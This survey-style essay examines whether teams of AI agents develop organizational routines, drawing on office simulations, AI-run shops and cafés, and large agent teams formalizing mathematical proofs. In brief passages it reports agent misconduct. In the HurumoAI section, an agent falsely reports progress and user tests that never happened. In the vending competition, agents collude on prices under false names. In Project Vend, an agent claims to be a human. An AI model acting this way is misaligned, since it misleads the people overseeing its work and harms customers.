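An AI with access to the staff could still use the records to decide what to ask. Invoices that go out late after a prompt dispatch suggest that something unrecorded happened in between, and comparing the stock record with the shelves would reveal the six scratched chairs. The AI would be much less likely to learn about problems that people fix before they show up anywhere. If the clerk polishes out a scratch before loading a chair, the record of that order looks the same as if the chair had been perfect.

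## Companies staffed by language-model agents

In some experiments, unlike in AutoBuddy-Bench, agents have worked in one company for months, sometimes with real money and customers. If agents can develop their own routines, a firm staffed by them might not need to copy a human firm.

Agents would have a routine in Nelson and Winter's sense if, by working together, they had settled on a way of responding to each other's signals. They should then get better at a job as they repeat it, and the pattern should survive the replacement of a member, as it usually does in human firms. Giving agents job titles isn't enough to give them a routine. An agent told to act as an accountant will send invoices, but the software that runs the agents may determine who acts when.

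This may not happen by itself. People remember by doing because practice changes them, whereas a language model normally stays the same while it works. An agent can use what it learned on the last job only if software saves the lesson and retrieves it at the right moment, or if developers later train the model on that work.

### Software teams with scripted roles

In 2023, two research systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, gave language-model agents the jobs of an imaginary software company. MetaGPT's product manager wrote requirements, an architect turned them into a design, and engineers wrote the code. ChatDev's agents talked in pairs through fixed stages of design, coding and testing. Researchers judged both systems mainly on whether their small programs ran and did what the user had asked. Good results showed that dividing a job into stages could help the models of 2023, which easily lost track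 of long tasks, but the designers rather than the agents had decided the order of work.

Newer models seem to need this kind of help less. In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, GPT-5.5, in several arrangements. The table compares OpenAI's coding agent Codex with MetaGPT and with their own design, in which one agent delegates work to an assistant and reviews the result.

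| Type of work | Codex | MetaGPT | Delegation and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing software | 85.9 | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| Revising software after feedback | 89.0 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| Applying business rules | 64.5 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Working in a computer terminal | 83.7 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| Writing research code | 40.9 | 41.2 | 46.4 |

MetaGPT's software company did slightly worse than Codex on four of the five tests. The model was the same, so the difference must come from how the software organized the work and the tools it provided. The arrangement with delegation and review did better, but Wei and colleagues were testing their own design, and it used about three and a half times as much text as Codex on research code. Some settings also differed between the arrangements, so small gaps in the table mean little.

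### One new employee among simulated colleagues

TheAgentCompany, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests a single agent as a new employee of a small software company. The company has real programs for managing projects, storing code and sharing files. According to *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025), language models play the colleagues, whom the agent may have to consult, and a script checks each task at several points and gives credit for partial work.

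The best model in the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24 percent of the 175 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 30 percent, but both models are now badly outdated. In one failure, an agent that couldn't find the right person on the company's chat system gave another user that person's name.

Some of the failures came from the tools. The original agents did much of their work through a web browser. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave six models exactly the right software commands for each task, scores rose by about 14 points and the cost per task fell by more than half. Scores rose by only about 5 points when the agents had to search for the commands themselves. Even the best models of 2025 failed almost all of seven harder tasks that the researchers wrote, such as repairing a broken application on Microsoft's cloud service. The agents often misidentified the fault or carried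 out only part of the repair. Each agent was working alone, so these failures provide little evidence of how agents coordinate.

A high score on TheAgentCompany would show that an agent can work in an unfamiliar office, but it couldn't show that agents had formed a routine. The agent's colleagues do little except answer questions, and the agent doesn't stay long enough to develop habits with them.

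### A year at a simulated software company

Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, used 15 agents to simulate a year at a software company. A boss and several managers broke the yearly plan into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, and workers in 11 roles carried out the tasks. The software saved each result with a record of which agent had produced it and what it relied on, so that agents could use it in later work. Simulating a full year cost $17.84 with GPT-4o-mini.

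The researchers first checked whether the company divided work among the roles as an expert thought it should. Weaker models gave too much to a few workers and hardly used others. To find out whether the company kept to its plans, the researchers had another language model turn each plan into a checklist, and had two models judge from the company's documents which items the company had completed. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most successful of the six models tested, the company completed 82 percent of its monthly items on time and 93 percent eventually. With GLM-4-Flash, it eventually completed only 68 percent of its weekly items, and Llama 3.1 couldn't write plans clear enough to check.

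These results are encouraging about memory, but the grading was lenient. The judges' instructions let them count a task as complete if the agents had started on its goal, or if partial work clearly contributed to it. People reviewed a tenth of the judgments, but they weren't customers who had to use the product. A good score shows that the company's documents stayed consistent with its plans, which is possible even if nobody wants its software.

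All six models were weak by 2026 standards, so the failures don't show what current agents would do. The successes don't establish that the agents developed a routine, because the designers wrote the roles and the permitted lines of delegation, and the software gave each task to the worker whose job description fitted it best. The completion rates are also averages over the year, so they can't show whether the agents worked together better in December than in January.

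### Six months at a simulated finance firm

OfficeTown, the simulation that Wei and colleagues built, comes closer to letting habits develop. In one run, 12 agents, all using GPT-5.5, staffed an imaginary firm called Juniper Financial Modelling for 181 simulated days. Each had a job, a boss, a private workspace and limits on which files it could see. The agents exchanged messages, held meetings, delegated work to assistants and sent poor work back. The software recorded what each agent owed to whom, its discussions awaiting a reply and its recent dealings with colleagues.

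Some of what the agents did looks like the start of a routine. In a meeting about a client that might run short of cash, agents from four parts of the firm worked out which data they needed, who would hand what to whom, and how to check the forecast. By the end, the firm's files included a reusable part for its spreadsheets. But the plan becomes a routine only if the agents keep using it, and they may never reuse the spreadsheet part.

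Wei and colleagues counted the firm's files, which grew from 27 at the start to 209 after 60 days, 376 after 120 and 497 at the end. The agents produced 182 new files in the first two months, 167 in the next two and 121 in the last two. The firm stayed busy, but these counts do not show whether it improved. Practice might have made the agents faster and raised the number of new files, but learning to reuse old work would have lowered it. The count also leaves out revisions, and nobody graded the files for this exercise.

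The researchers also made a benchmark of 406 tasks from 23 simulated organizations. Language models drafted the grading criteria, 71 professionals helped revise the tasks and criteria, and an agent passed a task only if its work met every required criterion. GPT-6 Astra passed 74 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 51 percent, and the older GPT-5.2 passed 21 percent. Better models help a lot, but even GPT-6 Astra missed at least one critical requirement in about a fifth of the tasks. Each test gives one agent a fixed copy of the files as they stood when the task came up. A high score therefore shows that an agent can continue work somebody else began, which would be useful when a firm replaces an employee, but not that a team has learned to work together.

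Training on this kind of work can change the model itself. Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on OfficeTown tasks with stronger models as teachers. Its score on GDPval, a separate test of professional work, rose from 66 to 74. This is closer to how people learn from practice, but the small model learned from its teachers, not from months of working on a team. It also gained skills that helped in other settings, whereas the knowledge Nelson and Winter describe is often useful only in one firm.

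### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, made by the AI testing company Andon Labs, tests whether one agent can keep a business going. The agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and has to order stock, set prices and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

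Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a newer version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under false names. They began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 because Opus 5 faced competitors.

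A good balance shows that an agent can stick to a sensible plan for a long time. The broken price agreement is more relevant to routines. It collapsed even though the agents had a whole year to punish cheating, unlike the agents in the study by Paliskara and colleagues, which met for a single task. However, the agreement was between competitors, and customers were better off without it.

### Anthropic's office shop

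Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business with real customers in Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling metal cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

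The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better software. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because several things changed at once, it is hard to say how much the better models contributed. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before placing an order. The researchers also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and they counted this requirement among the most effective changes. They compared such procedures to institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes.

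The comparison is a good one, but it was people who noticed the mistakes and wrote the procedures. The business kept going when a newer model replaced its shopkeeper partway through, and a routine should be able to survive such a change. But the business kept mostly the software and rules that people had provided, and the new shopkeeper was more capable than the old one.

Adding a boss helped much less. An agent called Seymour Cash set sales targets for Claudius, which also needed Cash's approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A third agent, which designed clothes and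 other branded goods, was more useful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

The excessive generosity was a failure of the model, since Claudius had shown it when working alone. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it act like a friend rather than a shopkeeper. Another problem appeared only when the two agents talked to each other, sometimes chatting all night and congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". This was a stable, shared pattern of behavior, with each message prompting the next, but it didn't help the shop. The researchers eventually fixed it with firmer instructions.

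The shop's customers tested the agents unusually hard, because many Anthropic employees enjoyed trying to trick them. One persuaded Claudius that the staff had elected a colleague as the shop's chief executive, and people had to put Cash back in charge. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system, and they found creative ways to get things for free. Futurism reports that the machine in their newsroom started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before going broke. An ordinary shop would have fewer such customers, but it would still deal with some suppliers and customers who cheat.

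### A start-up with AI executives

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a small company, HurumoAI, with AI agents as its executives and staff. He described the experience in Wired and on the podcast Shell Game. The agents could email, send messages and make phone calls, and each had a document summarizing what it had done.

The agent serving as head of technology reported progress and user tests that had never happened. The false report then went into its memory document, where nothing distinguished it from true entries. Levitt and March worried that organizations would draw the wrong lessons from experience, but in this case the experience itself was made up. Ratliff also once joked about a company retreat, and the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it, until they had used up the credit that paid for their work.

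Ratliff got more out of the agents in meetings with a set topic, chosen participants and a limit on how often each could speak. Again, a person had to design the way of working that helped. The company did produce a working prototype of an app. Ratliff's account is a reporter's story about models from 2025, with no measurements, so it is better evidence of how agents can go wrong than of how often they do.

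### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of businesses that employ people. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop that sells books, candles and games. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The staff do the physical work, and Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

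Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

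The policy was in Luna's memory, but a worker's late arrival didn't prompt Luna to look it up. In Nelson and Winter's terms, Luna had saved a rule without the link from a message to the action it calls for. There was no other manager to coordinate with, so the fault lay with one agent and its memory system. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was well behind Anthropic's best models by August 2026, so a newer model might have remembered the policy.

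Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity, found suppliers and got a permit for outdoor seating. But it ordered too much bread on some days and missed the ordering deadline on others. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explained that Mona forgets its past orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can read at one time.

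Mona, the AI that started a cafe in Stockholm, did not become reliable at the routine task of ordering bread, even with repetition. The cafe's baristas adapted better. According to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, they told Mona that they had no stove for the 120 eggs it had bought and that the eggs would probably explode in the oven it suggested. They eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that displayed the strangest purchases to customers.

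Neither business was doing well later in the year. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report that Andon Market was losing money fast. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that running Mona often cost at least as much as the café took in. Many new shops and cafés run by people also lose money, and with only one shop and one café, there is nothing to compare either against. The orders for gloves and eggs are better evidence about Mona than the losses are.

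### How to test agents for routines

None of these trials compared an experienced team of agents with one whose members had the same experience but had never worked together. The radio experiments made this comparison with students, and a simulation like OfficeTown could make it more easily. Researchers could run the same firm twice for six months from the same starting point, then form a team with half its members from each run.

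Suppose a team that has stayed together needs 10 hours to prepare a client's forecast, a new team needs 16, and a mixed team of experienced agents who haven't worked together needs 13. Experience saves the original team six hours. Three of those hours are saved even with new partners, and the other three depend on having worked with the same colleagues. The researchers would have to give each team the same shared files and some time to read them. Otherwise, the mixed team might be slower than the original only because it didn't know where things were.

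They could then replace one agent with a fresh copy of the model and time the team's recovery. If the new agent did as well as its predecessor after reading its notes, the routine would be in the records, and an owner could copy it to another firm along with the files. If the team recovered only after weeks of joint work, agents would have much the same problem as a new crane operator.

The researchers should also delete the original job descriptions after six months. If the agents kept dividing the work in the same way, and had no copy of the descriptions in their notes, the pattern would no longer depend on what the designers had written.

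## Large teams of AI copies on mathematics and software

The best evidence that copies of an AI can do the work of a large human group comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its agents proved that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid, the equations can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents did this in 88 hours. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, adds that formal verification took another 17 hours.

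Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about a century of continuous work, but that total doesn't show how much they cooperated. If most of them tried separate ideas and one succeeded, the result is better evidence for making many attempts than for teamwork. The agents may also have started from human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

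Two other projects show more about how large teams of agents divide their work. In both, the agents formalized a proof that people had already found, meaning they rewrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents had written a complete formal version in 11 days that August. Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

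In the first attempts, which failed, the agents made some early progress but then lost track of what they had finished and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all of a project's statements in one shared tree, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build it.

An agent facing a hard theorem could split it into smaller statements and prove the theorem assuming they were true. Other agents could then ask the platform which of these statements were ready to work on. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for results they might reuse.

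People did very little of the mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the run, the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the work, occasionally suggested what to do next.

The agents were bad at estimating how long work would take. One labeled a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one) as a few days' work, but another noticed that it depended on a result already estimated at months. Later, a step estimated at weeks took just over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. These mistakes probably did little harm, since any free agent could take any task that was ready and none had to keep to a schedule.

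The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and runs to about 13 million lines. Agents proved each theorem in isolation, which made the team fast but left the proof poorly organized and hard to maintain. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19 percent of the proof files needed individual repair.

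Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run with a newer model and no researcher steering it:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output, in tokens (short pieces of text) | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | A general-purpose database |

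One agent led and the other 999 helped. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and nobody told them how to organize themselves beyond that. The second team had an easier job than the first because it started with 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions used in those milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of a better model, a larger team and a head start.

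### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians worked out the complete list in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an excited Chinese account, nobody had read the whole proof. The proof is about as close as mathematics comes to Nelson and Winter's factory, which runs without anyone understanding all of it.

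Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that company staff directed dozens of agents, which formalized the proof in 24 days and 43.1 million lines. According to 虎嗅网, people first divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Lead agents then broke down the difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass it to another agent to prove, and finished work went into a shared repository. The agents wrote so quickly that rechecking became a bottleneck, and Axiom's engineers had to build a new system for storing results across many machines.

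The project used more human labor than the Fermat proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors, most of them engineers, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The published articles also contained problems, mostly misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The worst was in a 1986 argument by John Walter, where the agents found a counterexample to a step on which much of the rest depended.

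Axiom turned to Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. People worked out a new route based on a theory Solomon had published in 1976, and the agents proved the new theorem it required. The articles had a gap, and it helped that some of the people who had written them were still available. The agents might have found another route alone, but a newcomer to an industry couldn't count on such help from the incumbents.

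韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that 15 people once spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. FormaTheoria, an AI system built by a team led from Tsinghua University, formalized that theorem and three others in about seven months. Better tools probably account for part of the difference, and people still judged the doubtful cases.

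### What a proof checker replaces

The students who had trained together on radios worked well partly because they knew how far to trust each other. An agent can use another agent's theorem without information about who proved it or how reliable that agent usually is, because Lean has already checked the proof. The copies' shared blind spots don't matter much either, since the checker is a different kind of program and doesn't share them.

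This matters more as the project grows. Suppose human-style review let through one bad proof in a thousand. A tree of 29,511 theorems would then contain about 30 bad proofs, and the chance that it contained none would be

0.999^29,511 ≈ 0.00000000000015.

One faulty step can invalidate everything that depends on it, so a team with a review process that good would still almost certainly fail.

A formal language also gives messages a fixed meaning. In the furniture office, a new scheduler could misunderstand for weeks what the timber buyer meant by "confirmed". During the Fermat run, an agent used the name "Gamma", which had two meanings in the mathematical library, and Lean rejected the file as ambiguous. The agent worked out why and fixed it without having to learn how anyone else used the name.

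Agents can also prove statements out of order. FormaTheoria's network for one theorem contained 30,298 statements, and its longest chain had 458 layers, each depending on the one before. If every proof took an hour and had to wait for the proofs it depended on, even an unlimited number of agents would need 458 hours, so they could be at most about 66 times as fast as a single agent (30,298/458). On Prove2Me, an agent could prove the last statement in such a chain while others were still proving the first, because Lean needed only the statements, not their proofs, to check how they fitted together.

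An agent that builds on an unproved statement wastes its work if the statement is false, so Claude agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer argued that a false lemma was true and approved it. Another agent calculated a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma. Review among copies was less reliable than the checker, but it was useful where the checker couldn't help.

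Prove2Me checked each proof separately, so the team still had to check that together they formed one valid argument. The next morning, the team recompiled everything outside the platform, then built the whole proof as a single project. It also used an outside tool to confirm that the final statement was Fermat's Last Theorem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would have been useless.

*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to solve P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked solution is also easy to solve. After about twenty hours, 117 agents had proved 457 lemmas, and Maier saw no sign that they were closer to an answer. Twenty hours is too short to judge the agents, especially given the Navier–Stokes result. But the number of lemmas is a poor measure of progress. Lean checks whether a proof is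 correct, not whether the statement is worth proving, so agents could go on proving irrelevant statements forever.

The failed attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem show that a checker isn't enough to organize a team. The agents also needed a good record of what remained to be done.

### When more agents help

These projects didn't compare teams to the same number of agents working alone, but *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) did. The agents in a team shared a directory, had no fixed roles, and were tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. A team did as well as about four times as many independent agents, and larger teams had a larger advantage.

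For example, suppose one agent has a 2 percent chance of solving a puzzle. Five independent agents have a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty have a 33 percent chance. If five agents that communicate did as well as twenty independent ones, communicating would more than triple their chance of success. Park and colleagues also found a task that no agent could solve alone but a team solved reliably.

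In another test, agents had to shrink a program that recognizes handwritten digits while keeping it accurate. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working alone and 2,461 for the best human solution. These teams had no history together, so they gained from sharing discoveries without the practice that a human routine requires.

Independent agents sometimes did better than agents that shared notes when computing power was scarce or when there was no clear measure of progress. Reading another agent's notes takes effort, and it is hard to know which notes to follow if nobody can tell whether an idea is working. Much open-ended research lacks a clear measure of progress, so the gains on puzzles and compression may not carry over to it.

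FormaTheoria's developers measured a more modest benefit from working in parallel. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks at the same time but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time, and this was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. Hardware can also be a limit. In Martin's account, the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their runs with 100 agents on one machine because the machine ran short of memory, disk space or processing power.

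Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that the type of relationship between agents also matters. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, giving a clear request and getting back a definite result, but they struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A request to prove a lemma fits the first kind almost perfectly, while a marketing department's dealings with its sales force are closer to the second.

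Software is somewhere in between. In an experiment that Anthropic describes as an early prototype, parallel Claude agents with no lead agent built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Each session began with no memory of the last, so only the files carried work forward. An agent claimed a task so that others would leave it alone, usually choosing the next most obvious problem, and agents that got stuck often kept notes on what had failed. Most of the human effort went into designing an environment in which agents could tell whether they were making progress. But tests cover only some of the programs a compiler might be given, so agents relying on each other's code have less protection from errors than agents relying on each other's proofs.

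Better organization can also fix some of the problems that parallel work creates. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (November 2026) announced a formal version, about 16 million lines long, of a 7,500-page reference work on geometry. Axiom released it as a single library from which people and agents can import results directly. The duplication in the Fermat proof is therefore not inevitable when agents write mathematics on this scale.

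### From proofs to a factory

Some factory work has a check rather like Lean's. A worker can use a thread gauge to check whether a bolt will fit, no matter who made it, so two firms that have never dealt with each other can supply parts for the same machine. But the gauge measures only the thread, so a bolt made of brittle steel will pass and may break a year later.

Copies of an AI could probably divide up much of the design of a new factory, including machine programs, delivery schedules and drawings, because software can test these quickly. The rest would go more slowly. The Fermat team proved an average of about 2,700 theorems a day, but a furniture factory testing a glue that takes three months to fail would get only four rounds of results a year. The factory also can't assemble a chair until someone has worked out how to make the legs, though agents could plan both jobs at once.

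Failures are also harder to trace in a factory than in a proof. Lean reports the line where a proof goes wrong, but a loose joint could be due to the glue, the wood or the clamp. This difficulty is why Intel had to match a new plant to the original level by level. Nobody can check a factory by rerunning it, but a powerful enough computer can rebuild the entire Fermat proof in about six hours.

Factories can tolerate errors better than proofs can, because a bad chair wastes only that chair, while a bad lemma can invalidate every theorem that depends on it. A factory can therefore manage with checks that catch most faults, as long as the faults it misses aren't dangerous.

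An AI could also add checks where there are none. For the crane, a sensor that reported the gap in millimeters would let a new operator, or a new copy, do the job without first practicing with the worker on the ground. The AI would have to do the same for every other signal that mattered in the plant, including those the workers don't know they use.
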